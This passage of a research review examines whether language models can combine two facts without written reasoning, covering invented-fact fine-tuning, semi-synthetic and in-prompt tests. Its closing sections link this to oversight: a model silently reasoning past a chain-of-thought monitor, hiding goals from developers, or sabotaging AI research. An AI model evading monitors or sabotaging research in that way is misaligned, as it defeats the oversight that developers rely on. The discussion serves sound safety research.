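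However, random order is an easy baseline to beat, because single facts appear in text much more often than their combinations, so a model would tend to learn them first even if it memorised everything. Testing many checkpoints also gives a model many chances to get the right answer once by luck. Lucky answers should also have appeared before the model knew the single facts, and only one did, although early checkpoints may be too weak to produce a sensible guess.

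The analysis is the paper's clearest evidence that some latent reasoning arises in ordinary pretraining, because the researchers did not have to guess what was in this model's training data. It is also evidence that latent reasoning arose only rarely in a model of this size, since OLMo never answered the other 97 questions at any checkpoint they tested.

### What a document search can miss

Developers of commercial models train on licensed books and news archives, conversations, and material written for training. Two names that never appear together in 4.8 billion public documents may appear together in this data. The problem is worst for the strongest models, whose abilities matter most for oversight.

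Even with open data, a search finds only the names it is given. Gottesman and colleagues give the example of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team that writers also call "the Bills", "Buffalo" or "the team". A search for the full name misses documents that use only these other names, so the filter could miss a page that connects a player to a fact about his team. The same problem arises for people with stage names, maiden names or several spellings.

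Adding every alias to the search also retrieves irrelevant passages, because "Buffalo" matches pages about the city. Gottesman and colleagues found that the precision of such name searches (the share of retrieved passages that are about the intended entity) fell as low as 27%. The precision of their own method, which uses the labelled mentions, stayed above 97%.

In a filter like the one in SOCRATES, a false match removes a usable question and can worsen the imbalance between years and countries, while a missed match leaves in a question that the model may answer from memory. An experimenter mainly worried about spurious successes should therefore accept many false matches to avoid a few missed ones.

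Missed mentions may do less harm than one would expect from their number. Gottesman and colleagues found that models learn a fact better when the text names the entities explicitly, so a document that refers to a singer only as "he" or "the former Beatle" is a weaker source for a shortcut than one that uses his name. However, this finding comes from models with at most 1 billion parameters, and larger models are probably better at working out whom a pronoun refers to.

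In pretraining, a model learns from fixed-length chunks of text rather than whole documents. Many developers join unrelated documents end to end before cutting them into chunks, so names from different documents can end up in the same chunk, and names far apart in a long document may never share one. A model could in principle learn a link between names from different documents that the search would miss, but such names share a chunk only by chance, and few pairs would do so often enough for a model to learn anything from them.

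Synthetic text is harder to rule out as a source of shortcuts. A program can generate millions of sentences that combine facts from Wikidata, including combinations that no person would think to write. Websites can publish these sentences as trivia, and developers can generate them privately to improve their models. Such text would mention a person alongside the Nobel laureate of her birth year, and Yang's team chose pairs like this because human writers have no reason to mention them. A search of older documents would not find these sentences. This matters little for the OLMo analysis, because the data is open, but it matters more with each new generation of commercial models.

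An experiment with small models shows how much such text could raise a score. Karmim and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 on short biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with one friend and one enemy. The training text gave single facts about everyone, but it included combined facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend, for only some of them.

After further training on two-hop questions, the model correctly answered up to 76% of new questions about people in the first group, but only 1% to 2% of those about the second group, whatever the format of the combined facts. It reached 71% for the first group even when the combined facts were in a database-like format that left out the bridge entity's name. That 71% would look like latent reasoning to a tester who had no record of the training data. Karmim and colleagues think the models had learned associations specific to those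 people rather than a general method of combining facts.

### Why countries might be easier

If shortcuts do not explain the 80% on country questions, the gap between countries and years may come from what models practice in training. Text often moves from a person or city to a country and then to that country's language, laws or capital, so silently retrieving the country and keeping it available helps a model predict what comes next. Text rarely moves from a person to their birth year and then to who won a prize that year. A model may therefore have learned to combine facts through countries but not through years, which would be real latent reasoning with a narrow range.

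A less favourable explanation is that the filters work less well for countries. A country and the things associated with it have many names and adjectives. If a model has read thousands of sentences that link a person to French things, it may find the right French answer even though no document mentions both the person and that answer. Whether this counts as a shortcut depends partly on the definition, because a model that goes from the person to "French", and from "French" to the answer, has done something very close to two hops.

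The results of Karmim and colleagues bear on the choice between these explanations. In their experiment, accuracy stayed at 2% with only combined facts that named the bridge entity, and rose only with text that left the bridge out. If large models learned as these small ones did, sentences that name the country along the way, which must be very common, would teach them little about silent reasoning. Sentences that skip the country would help, but they put the head and answer in the same document, and SOCRATES removes every pair for which its search finds such a document. The 80% would then be difficult to explain unless the search had missed many documents.

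Large models probably learn somewhat differently. The main experiments used a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and only two invented relations, friend and enemy. Karmim and colleagues argue that size would make no difference because adding parameters cannot supply a missing training signal, but they tested this only up to 774 million parameters and without the added text. They also leave open whether related facts that appear near each other in long natural documents could have the same effect as their combined sentences.

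Gemini 3 Pro's success on questions like the one about Tesla and radon counts against the strictest version of their claim. A defender could reply that Tesla, unlike the invented people in the second group, appears in plenty of other text that combines facts about him. SOCRATES itself provides some evidence that the models really reasoned about countries, because their hidden states represented the bridge entity more often on the kinds of question where they scored higher.

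If the practice explanation is right, a model should score highest on questions about the countries that its training text most often uses as an intermediate step, even after controlling for how well the model knows each single fact. Researchers could test this on a model with open training data, but SOCRATES is too small for the test because its 166 country questions are spread over many countries. A larger set would have to pass the same filter that made country questions scarce.

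## Teaching a model invented facts: the fully synthetic test

Document searches can reduce doubt about what a model has read, but they cannot remove it. Inventing the facts avoids most of this problem. For example, an experimenter might write a fine-tuning set in which Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. If the couple and the city exist only in that set, no quiz site or encyclopedia can have connected them.

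The example comes from the experiment behind Balesni and colleagues' "two-hop curse" claim. They used one set of training documents to teach models who was married to whom, and a separate set to teach them where each spouse was born. Then, without CoT, the models had to name the city where Russ's spouse was born.

### What a success would show

Keeping the facts in separate documents matters as much as inventing them. If one document contained both facts, "Russ" and "Showing" would appear together, and the model could learn to go straight from one to the other, as it can from "Imagine" to Yoko Ono. When each document contains only one fact, the two names never appear together, so the model can't memorise a direct link between them. Invented names also give no hint of the answer if the experimenter pairs them arbitrarily.

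One shortcut remains, because fine-tuning teaches the model which words are cities in this invented world. The model can ignore Russ, guess a city, and sometimes be right. The comparison with shuffled answers controls for this. A model that ignores Russ is as likely to guess a stranger's birthplace as Hay's, so guessing alone cannot make the true answers more probable than the shuffled ones. If the model clearly favours the true answers, it has almost certainly used the link through Hay.

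Success in this test is therefore much stronger evidence of latent reasoning than success on real facts. The experimenter can read every sentence that could have taught the model a shortcut, rather than having to argue that a shortcut was unlikely.

### Why a failure shows less

A model that cannot combine facts will fail the test, but so might a model that can combine facts learned in pretraining but not facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning. Pretraining data mentions John Lennon in many contexts and in connection with hundreds of other facts, while the fine-tuning data mentions Hay, as a person, in only two facts.

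Some made-up numbers show the asymmetry. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can reason latently. Suppose also that a model with the ability passes the test half the time, because the setup is artificial, and that a model without it passes 1% of the time by luck. A pass then raises the observer's estimate to 98%, but a failure lowers it only to 34%. If the setup is so artificial that a model with the ability passes just 10% of the time, a pass still raises the estimate to 91%, while a failure lowers it only to 48%.

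How much a failure counts thus depends on how closely fine-tuned facts resemble pretrained ones. Balesni and colleagues argued that they are alike because both show the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer questions that go from B to A. For example, a model that has learned that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space may not be able to name the first woman in space. Researchers have observed this in models that learned their facts by pretraining on natural text, by pretraining on synthetic text and by fine-tuning. The argument has some force, but it shows only that the three kinds of training share one weakness. They could still differ in whether a model can combine the facts it learns.

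### The training set

The researchers made 693 triplets, each consisting of a person, the person's spouse and the spouse's birth city. They chose names that are single tokens for Llama 3, which is why the city has the odd name "Showing". One probability then covers the whole answer, which makes the loss easy to compute. Before each question, they told the model that the people were characters in a fictional saga called "Spouses".

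Each triplet yields four question-answer pairs.

| Question | Type of answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who is Russ married to? | Single fact | Russ is married to Hay. |
| In which city was Hay born? | Single fact | Hay was born in Showing. |
| In which city was Russ's spouse born? | With CoT | The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing. |
| In which city was Russ's spouse born? | Without CoT | Showing |

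The facts run in the same direction as the two-hop question, from Russ to Hay to Showing, so the reversal curse cannot explain a failure.

The researchers used templates to write each pair in 30 ways, because a model that sees a fact in only one wording may learn the sentence without being able to use the fact. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a model trained on biographies of 100,000 invented people learned them almost perfectly after seeing each person 1,350 times. But after it was fine-tuned to answer questions about half of the people, it could answer almost none about the other half. Adding variety to the biographies made the knowledge usable. Without the 30 wordings, a model might have failed two-hop questions for the same reason.

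The model trained on all four pairs for each of 450 "demonstrated" triplets. For the other 243, which the paper calls "undemonstrated", it trained on only the two single facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test.

| Group | Triplets | Single-fact pairs | Two-hop pairs with CoT | Two-hop pairs without CoT | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | 450 | 27,000 | 13,500 | 13,500 | 54,000 |
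| Undemonstrated | 243 | 14,580 | Test only | Test only | 14,580 |
| Total | 693 | 41,580 | 13,500 | 13,500 | 68,580 |

The total is 450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580.

The demonstrated triplets teach the task. They show the model that a question about where someone's spouse was born can be answered with just a city name, and training on them encourages a general way of getting from the person to the city. They can't be used for testing, because the model has been trained on their two-hop answers and may have memorised them. The test uses the undemonstrated triplets. If Russ is in one of these, the training documents state that he is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing, but no document mentions Russ and Showing together.

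The demonstrations may not push a model strongly towards composition, since it could also memorise the 450 answers. Picking one city out of 450 takes about 9 bits of information, so the whole list takes about 4,000 bits. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) starts from an earlier estimate that a transformer can store about 2 bits of facts per parameter. On that estimate, the list would fill the equivalent of 2,000 of Llama 3's 8 billion parameters, so storage limits did not push the model to combine facts. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. Each spouse appears in exactly two single facts and one two-hop fact, and earlier work suggests that this ratio affects whether a model learns to combine facts or memorises the answers.

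### Good written reasoning, no latent reasoning

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four answered the single-fact questions with high accuracy and did well on the new two-hop questions with CoT. Without CoT, they performed at chance level on the two-hop questions, and Llama 3's accuracy averaged zero over three training runs.

With 243 possible answers, a random guesser would get about one question right, so accuracy barely distinguishes chance performance from zero. The loss is more sensitive, and the researchers could compute it for Llama 3 and Qwen. Throughout training, both models' loss on the correct answers stayed nearly identical to their loss on shuffled answers, so neither showed even a weak preference for the right city.

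The researchers reported only accuracy for the two OpenAI models. GPT-4o also did worse with CoT than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which they found odd. They suspected OpenAI's fine-tuning service, because another study had found that GPT-4o generalised less well than GPT-4o-mini from facts taught that way. The result for GPT-4o, the largest of the four models, is therefore the least informative, and the experiment is a poor guide to how the failure changes with model size.

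The models failed specifically at combining these facts silently. Their other scores show that they knew the facts and could combine them in writing. Training included 13,500 pairs each of immediate answers and written reasoning, but only the written reasoning generalized to new people.

The models may still be able to combine other facts silently. All 693 triplets use the same two relations, spouse and birth city, so the test contains only one type of two-hop question. On real facts, the scores in SOCRATES ranged from about 6% to above 80% depending on the type of question.

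The design may also make failure likely for any transformer. Johnston and colleagues trained small models (250,000 to 15 million parameters) from scratch on questions about invented people. The models could answer a new two-hop question only if the training data included its first fact as the first hop of some other two-hop question and its second fact as the second hop of another. Seeing both facts only in single questions was not enough. Johnston and colleagues think a transformer has to learn each fact twice, once in earlier layers for use as a first hop and once in later layers for use as a second hop.

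The undemonstrated triplets do not meet those conditions, because both of their facts appear only as single questions. A small model like those of Johnston and colleagues would probably fail on Russ, Hay and Showing even after learning to combine other facts. Those models are at least 500 times smaller than Llama 3 and had no pretraining on ordinary text, so the same rule may not hold for Llama 3. Still, this is one way a model could score zero despite being able to combine facts.

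### Changing the training mixture

The training data could have caused the failure. The examples with CoT might have taught the model to depend on written reasoning, or the examples with immediate answers might have taught it to memorise. To check this, the researchers trained Llama 3 on two reduced mixtures, one without the two-hop CoT examples and one without any two-hop examples, which left only single facts.

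Accuracy on single facts hardly changed. Accuracy with CoT fell a lot in both cases, which means much of the models' success at written reasoning came from the examples. Without CoT, the loss stayed at chance level for every mixture.

So neither kind of example was suppressing an ability the model would otherwise have shown. But the check only removed data, so it did not test whether adding more relations, or several two-hop questions about each person, would have taught the model to combine facts.

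### Forcing the facts into the right order

Balesni and colleagues then tried to fix the failure, starting with where the model stored the two facts. If fine-tuning had stored the second-hop fact in an earlier layer than the first-hop fact, the model could not chain them in one forward pass.

Random placement of the facts cannot explain a score of zero. Suppose fine-tuning puts each fact in one of Llama 3's 32 layers at random. Both facts land in the same layer 1 time in 32, and otherwise either is equally likely to come first, so the first-hop fact comes before the second-hop fact in about 48% of cases. A model with no other problem would therefore answer roughly half of the questions correctly. If it stored two copies of each fact in random layers, the order would fail only when both copies of the first-hop fact came after both copies of the second-hop fact. This happens in one of six equally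 likely arrangements, so the model would succeed about 83% of the time.

The placement might not be random, though. The two kinds of fact look alike during training, and if fine-tuning stored both in the same few layers, almost every pair could be in the wrong order. To exclude this, the researchers trained Llama 3 in stages:

1. They taught it the first-hop facts while updating only layers 0 to 12.
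2. They taught it the second-hop facts while updating only layers 12 to 24.
3. They trained it on the two-hop examples while updating all layers.

They went through the stages twice to limit how much the model forgot between stages. For comparison, they trained another copy in the same stages but updated every layer each time.

Training in stages did not work. The loss without CoT dropped slightly but remained close to chance, and accuracy fell on single facts and on two-hop questions with CoT.

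This result counts against the idea that putting the facts in order is enough. Order may still matter, because the researchers tried only one division of the layers, and some evidence suggests it was a bad one. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, fine-tuned OLMo 7B on single invented facts and tested whether it could combine each one with a real fact. They repeated the training with some layers frozen, so that training could not change them, and counted how many wrong options the model ranked above the correct answer.

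| Frozen layers | Invented fact is the first hop | Invented fact is the second hop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Last 8 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| All | 9.25 | 9.5 |

The model recalled the invented facts perfectly in every case except the last, where it had learned nothing. But it could use a new fact as a second hop only if training could change the last eight layers. OLMo 7B has 32 layers, like Llama 3 8B. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 its second-hop facts in layers 12 to 24 and kept the last eight frozen at that stage. If Llama 3 works like OLMo, they stored the link from Hay to Showing where the model could not use it to answer a two-hop question. A fairer test of the layer explanation would put the second-hop facts in the last eight layers.

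### Rewarding the model for representing the bridge

The other repair concerned the bridge entity. Ordinary training rewards the model for the right final answer, whether it got there through Hay or from memory. The researchers added a second reward for having Hay in mind, so to speak, partway through the network. They took the hidden state h after layer 10, at the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge ("Russ's spouse"), and added a term to the loss:

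L = L_LM + c · L_aux

Here L_LM is the ordinary loss on the text, L_aux measures how poorly h represents the bridge entity, and c is the weight on L_aux. They tried two versions of L_aux.

- The logit-lens version treats h as if it were the model's final hidden state and converts it into probabilities for the next token. L_aux is −log p(e2), which is small when h makes "Hay" a likely word to say.
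- The embedding version compares h with the vector that the model uses for "Hay" when the word enters the first layer. L_aux is the negative of their cosine similarity, which is lowest when both vectors point in the same direction.

The researchers tried several layers and weights and kept the best. Neither version raised accuracy without CoT.

The measurements of L_aux suggest why. The researchers report that L_aux fell to zero on the training questions, so the model had learned to represent the right spouse for those. On the test questions, it stayed close to chance, with a logit-lens loss of around 10 or higher, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000 or lower for the correct name. The model had apparently memorised which spouse to represent for each training question instead of learning to look up spouses in general.

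The experiment therefore doesn't answer its most interesting question, which is whether a model that represents Hay can go on to retrieve Showing. Answering it requires a model that represents Hay on the test questions, and this training did not produce one. The result does show that adding either loss to this training set is not enough to fix the problem. The researchers also point out that both losses reward the model for representing the bridge but not for using it to look up the next fact. A loss that rewarded this use would be harder to compute.

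A different target for the hidden state might have worked better. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* retested both losses in an easier setting, where the invented fact linked a fictional person to a real entity. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 17% of the two-hop questions after ordinary fine-tuning, 17% with the embedding loss and 22% with the logit-lens loss. It correctly answered 49% when the added loss instead pulled the hidden state towards the original model's state after it processed the entity's name in a neutral sentence.

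Training on the bridge's hidden state can thus help a great deal, at least when the bridge is a real entity. The method may not transfer to Russ and Hay, because it takes its target from the model's existing representation of the bridge entity, and before fine-tuning, Llama 3 associated "Hay" mainly with dried grass.

### How the conclusion changed

The first version of the paper appeared on 25 November 2024. Its abstract suggested that language models lack a general capability for latent multi-hop reasoning, and the researchers compared this failure to the reversal curse. They also thought the result was good news for safety, because a model might need latent reasoning to hide a goal from its developers.

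The 2025 revision, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, concludes that models are undeniably capable of latent two-hop reasoning, though little of the evidence had changed since the earlier version.

| Evidence | First version, 2024 | Revised version, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Two invented facts, separate documents | Chance level | Chance level |
| Layer order and added losses | Both fail | Both fail |
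| Two invented facts, same document or prompt | Above chance | Above chance |
| One invented fact and one real fact | Not tested | About 20% correct without CoT |
| Real facts | 9 models, as support for the curse | 19 models, as context |

Both versions report the same failure on Russ, Hay and Showing, and the same failed attempts to fix it. The first version already reported that models could combine invented facts that appeared together. It concluded from this that latent reasoning works only for facts the model has seen together, and the revised version drops the word "only".

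The new evidence comes from an experiment with one invented fact and one real fact. Feng and colleagues had published similar results in December 2024, days after the first version appeared. The revised paper builds on their setup and uses Llama 3 8B, the same model that had scored zero when both facts were invented. The model had learned the two facts separately and had never seen the fictional person together with the answer, so one clear success was enough to refute the general claim.

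The change also affected how the researchers treated results on real facts. In the first version, they took it as independent support for the curse that models without CoT got every question wrong in more than half of the categories. They suggested that successes in the other categories might come from memory or shortcuts. Both interpretations are reasonable, but together they mean that almost no result on real facts could have counted against the curse. The revised paper uses such results only as context for its other experiments.

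Results from newer models would have made the 2024 claim hard to defend in any case. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31% of two-hop questions about unrelated real facts without CoT, though every model tested was at or near chance on four-hop questions.

The narrower finding still holds. Without writing out their reasoning, the four models could not combine two invented facts they had learned from separate documents. The revised paper offers a possible cause but acknowledges that it does not explain why replacing one of the invented facts with a real one makes such a difference.

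## How the verdict changes with the setup

Llama 3 8B learned from separate documents who Russ's spouse was and where that spouse was born, but it could not name the birthplace of Russ's spouse. It passed some of the easier versions of the task that Balesni and colleagues also gave it.

| Where the two facts come from | Llama 3 8B's result without CoT |
|---|---|
| Two invented facts, in separate training documents | Chance level |
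| Two invented facts, next to each other in one training document | Accuracy above zero, loss better than chance |
| The same, with 3 other couples in the document | Lower accuracy, still above chance |
| The same, with 10 other couples | Accuracy at chance, loss better than chance |
| Two invented facts, in the prompt with 10 other couples | Accuracy above zero |
| One invented fact and one real fact | About 20% correct, loss better than chance |

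The verdict on whether Llama 3 8B "can reason latently" thus depends on which row one reads. But a pass is good evidence of latent reasoning only if the change that made the task easier did not also let the model use a shortcut.

### Both facts in one document

For the first variation, the researchers kept the same couples and questions but put each couple's two facts in one training document. They always put the marriage before the birthplace so that the reversal curse could not interfere. The model then answered some of the new two-hop questions without CoT.

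Putting the facts in a shared document brings back the co-occurrence that separate documents had excluded, so the score may have improved only because the model memorised a direct link from Russ to Showing. Balesni and colleagues suggest this as a reason why the shared document helps.

They also tried separating the two facts with other text. Details about the couple, such as their heights and their fondness for climbing, made little difference, but facts about other couples lowered accuracy more. With three other couples in the document, accuracy was about 5%. With ten, it fell to chance level, although the model's loss was still lower on the correct answers than on shuffled ones.

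The researchers interpret that lower loss as a sign that the model still learned some two-hop reasoning, but simple association would also produce it. A document about Russ and ten other couples names 11 cities. If the model learned which cities appeared with Russ but not who was born where, it would give each city a probability of 1/11, for a loss of 2.4. Spreading probability evenly over all 243 answers in the test would give a loss of 5.5. Shuffling the answers does not detect this association, because a shuffled answer usually comes from a document that does not mention Russ. The check works in the original experiment only because no city appears in the same document as Russ.

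A reader raised much the same objection in the comments on Balesni and colleagues' blog post, and proposed comparing the model's accuracy with that of random picks from the document. One of the researchers agreed that success with a shared document "probably doesn't count as true reasoning" and wished they had run the comparison. The reader then repeated the experiment with three other couples, got an accuracy of about 25% with one random seed, and became much more confident that the model was reasoning. However, a document with four couples names four cities, so picking one at random would also give 25% accuracy.

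A better test is to count how often the model gives a wrong city from the right document. If it names the correct city, Showing, far more often than the other three, remembering the document is not enough to explain its answers. For this test, every wording of the document should include the same four couples. Otherwise, Showing may be the only city that always appears with Russ. The order of the facts also matters. In Balesni and colleagues' example, the marriages and birthplaces are in the same order, so a model could match the second person to the second city without using the spouse.

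### Both facts in the prompt

The second variation involved no training. The researchers put the facts about Russ and Hay in the prompt, mixed in random order with those about ten other couples, and asked the two-hop question. Llama 3 8B again scored above zero without CoT. Attention, the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on earlier ones, can reach both facts directly, so the model did not have to recall either.

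A score above zero is weak evidence here, since a random choice among the 11 cities in the prompt would be right 9% of the time. Detkov and colleagues provide much stronger evidence from newer models in *ImplicitHop*, published in October 2026. They took chains of facts from Wikidata, gave every person, place and thing an invented name, and listed the facts in the prompt along with 16 decoy chains that used the same relations. A model that chose a chain at random and answered with its end would be right about 6% of the time.

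With written reasoning switched off, three large open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, all answered 100% of the two-hop questions and at least 94% of the three-hop questions. The models could not have memorised the answers, because the names were new, and the decoys prevented them from simply picking the only city in the prompt. These models can evidently combine two facts without writing down the intermediate one, at least when both facts are in the prompt. At six hops, however, Kimi's accuracy was 29% and the other two models were at chance.

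Ignoring distracting statements in a prompt seems to be a skill that not every model has learned. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that language models tend to guess at random when the prompt contains such statements. A three-layer transformer that they trained on the task also guessed at random for a long time, then abruptly reached 100% accuracy.

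A later part of *Physics of Language Models*, from 2026, reports a similar failure in models with up to 8 billion parameters that had only been pretrained. The prompt gave the birth years of three people and said that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them. The models had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. The best models reached about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first.

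This task looks easier than finding the right chain among 16 decoys, which DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron did perfectly. Those three models are far larger and were trained further after pretraining, and either difference could explain the gap. The smaller models really do fail the task, so this isn't a false failure in the usual sense. It is misleading only if taken as evidence that transformers in general cannot combine two sentences.

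### One invented fact and one real fact

A test that supplies both facts in the prompt does not show whether a model can combine facts from memory. To test this while ruling out memorised answers, Feng and colleagues taught a model one new fact and relied on its existing knowledge for the other. For example, they taught it that John Doe lives in Tokyo and tested whether it could say what language people speak in John Doe's city. All their new facts concerned cities, so Balesni and colleagues extended this semi-synthetic setup to many more kinds of entity.

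The researchers wrote 17 sets of around 20 facts, each linking a fictional person to something real. In one set, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. After training on that set, Llama 3 8B had to answer questions such as "Consider the favorite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen. What is its release year?" It could also be asked who created the language (Martin Odersky). They trained a separate copy of the model on each set, three times over, and used 63 kinds of question in all.

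On average, the model correctly answered more than 99% of the questions about the new facts, about 65% of those about the real facts, and about 20% of the two-hop questions without CoT. Its loss on the correct two-hop answers was also well below its loss on shuffled answers.

The 20% should be compared with the 65%. Since the model knows nearly all the first hops, it could answer at most about 65% of the two-hop questions by combining facts. Its score is 31% of that maximum (20/65).

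Correcting for guessing lowers this somewhat. The researchers restricted the model to answers that were valid somewhere in the test set, so with 20 possible answers a blind guess would be right 5% of the time. If the model guessed correctly at that rate whenever it did not know, it knew about 63% of the second hops and combined the facts in about 16% of cases, a quarter of what its knowledge allowed. In a rerun of the benchmark in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, accuracy was 17% on two-hop questions and 67% when the question named the real entity, which is also about a quarter before correcting for guessing.

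Accuracy varied widely with the kind of entity, as it did in SOCRATES, so neither "a third" nor "a quarter" is a stable property of the model.

### Why mixing the facts makes a better test

The semi-synthetic test avoids the main weakness of each of the other two designs. Nadia Hassan-Virtanen appears only in sentences the experimenter wrote, and none of them mentions Martin Odersky. The model also learned only one of the two facts in an unusual way, since it learned about Scala in pretraining.

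This makes a pass about as convincing as one with two invented facts, while giving a capable model a better chance of passing. Balesni and colleagues overstate slightly when they say that no shortcut could produce above-chance performance in this experiment. One of their examples gives Finland as Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's country of birth, and Virtanen is one of the most common surnames in Finland. A model could guess the country from her name and then answer a question about Finland without using the fact it had been taught. Her surname would not help it guess that she likes Scala, so this objection does not undermine the overall result. Asking the model the two-hop questions before fine-tuning would show how much names contribute.

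The setup also doesn't control for the model's earlier practice. Text about software might mention the creator of the language behind some program without naming Scala, which would give the model practice in using Scala as a silent intermediate step. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* that such practice was decisive in a small transformer trained from scratch. The model learned to combine an unpractised first hop with a second hop it had used in other two-hop questions, but it never learned to do so when only the first hop was practised. If Llama 3 works in the same way, the 20% measures how well it can combine a new fact with a well-practised one, and its score on rarely discussed entities would be lower.

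The result also helps to interpret Karmim and colleagues' finding that small models could combine facts only about people who had appeared in combined facts during pretraining. Nadia had never appeared in any text, yet the model could sometimes reason from her to Odersky. For a large model, it may be enough for the bridge entity to have appeared in combined facts.

Balesni and colleagues tested new facts only as first hops, whereas Feng and colleagues also had some success with them as second hops. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, success in either position often required certain learning rates, which set how much each training example changes the model. An experimenter who chose another rate would have reported a failure. Balesni and colleagues tuned their learning rate carefully, so their 20% result comes from favourable conditions.

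Replacing one invented fact with a real one may not explain why the score rose from zero to 20%, because the two experiments also differ in other ways. The model learned around 20 facts in one and nearly 1,400 in the other. "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen" is a distinctive name, whereas "Hay" and "Showing" are ordinary words that already meant something else. The semi-synthetic questions also come in two sentences, so the model can work out the bridge entity at the end of the first, before the second specifies which fact about it is needed.

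In preliminary runs, the researchers found that the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of paraphrases did not explain the difference. They do not mention testing the names, the wording or the number of facts. A better-controlled comparison would keep Nadia and the two-sentence question but replace Scala with an invented language, and teach the model who created it in a separate document. I expect the use of a real entity to matter most, but the existing experiments do not isolate its effect.

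### From memory, from the prompt and on a graph

In ImplicitHop, Detkov and colleagues make a more direct comparison by testing the same models both on renamed facts given in the prompt and on real facts the models had to combine from memory. They used a memory question only if the model could answer every single-fact question behind it. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron solved every two-hop chain when the facts were in the prompt, but only 37% to 64% from memory. With four or more hops, none of them solved more than 12% from memory.

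Even those figures may overstate latent reasoning. To remove shortcuts, Detkov and colleagues dropped any chain in which two non-neighbouring entities had a direct link in Wikidata or one entity's name appeared in the name of an earlier one. They did not check whether the entities appear together in text. One of their examples asks for the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. Wikidata is unlikely to link the film directly to 1946, but many pages about *Jaws* also say when Steven Spielberg was born. A document search like the one behind SOCRATES would probably reject this question, and ImplicitHop's use of popular entities makes such cases more likely.

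This weakness affects only questions about real entities, because no document can link invented names. Removing shortcuts would lower the memory scores and leave the prompt scores at 100%, so the true gap is probably wider than reported.

In a third condition, the prompt gave the models the facts with real names. At six hops the models scored 36% to 71%, compared with 4% to 29% for invented names and 2% to 6% from memory alone. Detkov and colleagues point out that the models could draw on both the prompt and memory. The models could also have used looser associations. With 17 chains in the prompt, a model that fails to follow the right one can still pick the ending that best suits the starting point, such as a French city for a French novelist.

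The other half of ImplicitHop seems to contradict the perfect scores. Detkov and colleagues drew random networks of 50 to 60 nodes and gave each node a two-letter label. The prompt listed every link in the form "AB-CD". Given one node, the same three models correctly named a node directly linked to it 99% to 100% of the time, but a node exactly two links away only 9% to 40% of the time.

Some of those answers would be right by luck. Each node has three links on average, so roughly eight nodes lie two links from the starting point, and a random pick would succeed about 14% of the time. About 13 nodes lie three links away, which raises that rate to about 25%. The models scored 12% to 24% at that distance, no better than random picks.

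The worded chains show that these models can take two steps through information in their prompt, although the graph results alone would suggest that they barely can. The difficulty must therefore come from something else about the graphs. In a worded chain, the question states the route, and each step has one matching fact. In a graph, the model has to choose among several branches and check that the node it reaches is not also linked directly to the start. The graph's labels are arbitrary, and each may appear on either side of the hyphen. Models have also read far more sentences about directors and birthplaces than lists of letter pairs.

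These differences concern either the format of the facts or the search the question requires. Writing the graph's links as sentences would change only the format, while replacing the graph with chains listed as bare pairs would change only the search. Detkov and colleagues report neither test, so it is unclear whether format or search matters more.

In an easy setup, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* gave Claude Opus 4.5 a lookup table for every hop. When the tables and the question were repeated, the model answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones, although no model could do four hops from memory. The author notes that answering from the tables requires only matching strings of text. The number of hops is therefore a poor measure of difficulty when tests present the facts differently.

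### Whether trivia can stand in for other reasoning

One doubt Balesni and colleagues have about their own experiments is that fine-tuning may store facts differently from pretraining. The semi-synthetic result partly addresses this by showing that a model can use at least some fine-tuned facts as a first hop. Adding invented facts to the pretraining data of a large model would be a better test, but few organisations other than AI developers could afford it.

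They also doubt that trivia questions can represent reasoning about a task at hand, where the model may already have the relevant facts in its prompt. ImplicitHop suggests this difference could matter a great deal, because an agent with the code and instructions in its prompt may be able to combine facts that it could not combine from memory.

Two-hop questions could also make a model look more capable than it is. They specify which facts to use and in what order, while an agent planning something harmful would have to work that out itself. In this respect, the agent's task is more like finding a path through a graph, which the same models did badly.

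A reader of the January 2026 study asked whether any realistic plan for sabotaging AI research would involve relevant facts that the model had not already seen together. The author replied that the facts probably would not be in the model's prompt at the best opportunities for sabotage, but that they would be much more closely associated than those in his questions. He still considers the tests useful because they may reveal a general weakness in what models can do in one forward pass.

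A spurious success can still matter for oversight. A memorised link lets a model reach the answer without writing anything down, and a monitor reading its chain of thought would miss the step whether the model recalled it or reasoned it out. For oversight, whether the model reasoned matters less than whether it will have similar links available for the harmful task.

Latent reasoning doesn't always require combining facts one after another. The same study also tested whether models could add two recalled numbers, such as the atomic number of an element and the age at which someone died. Neither number depends on the other, so a model can look up both at the same time. Claude Opus 4.5 got 86% of these sums right when the question was repeated five times, but only 7% when it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89% to 36% with extra filler text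 after the question. Opus 4.5 could therefore appear very good or very bad at combining two facts silently, depending on the task.

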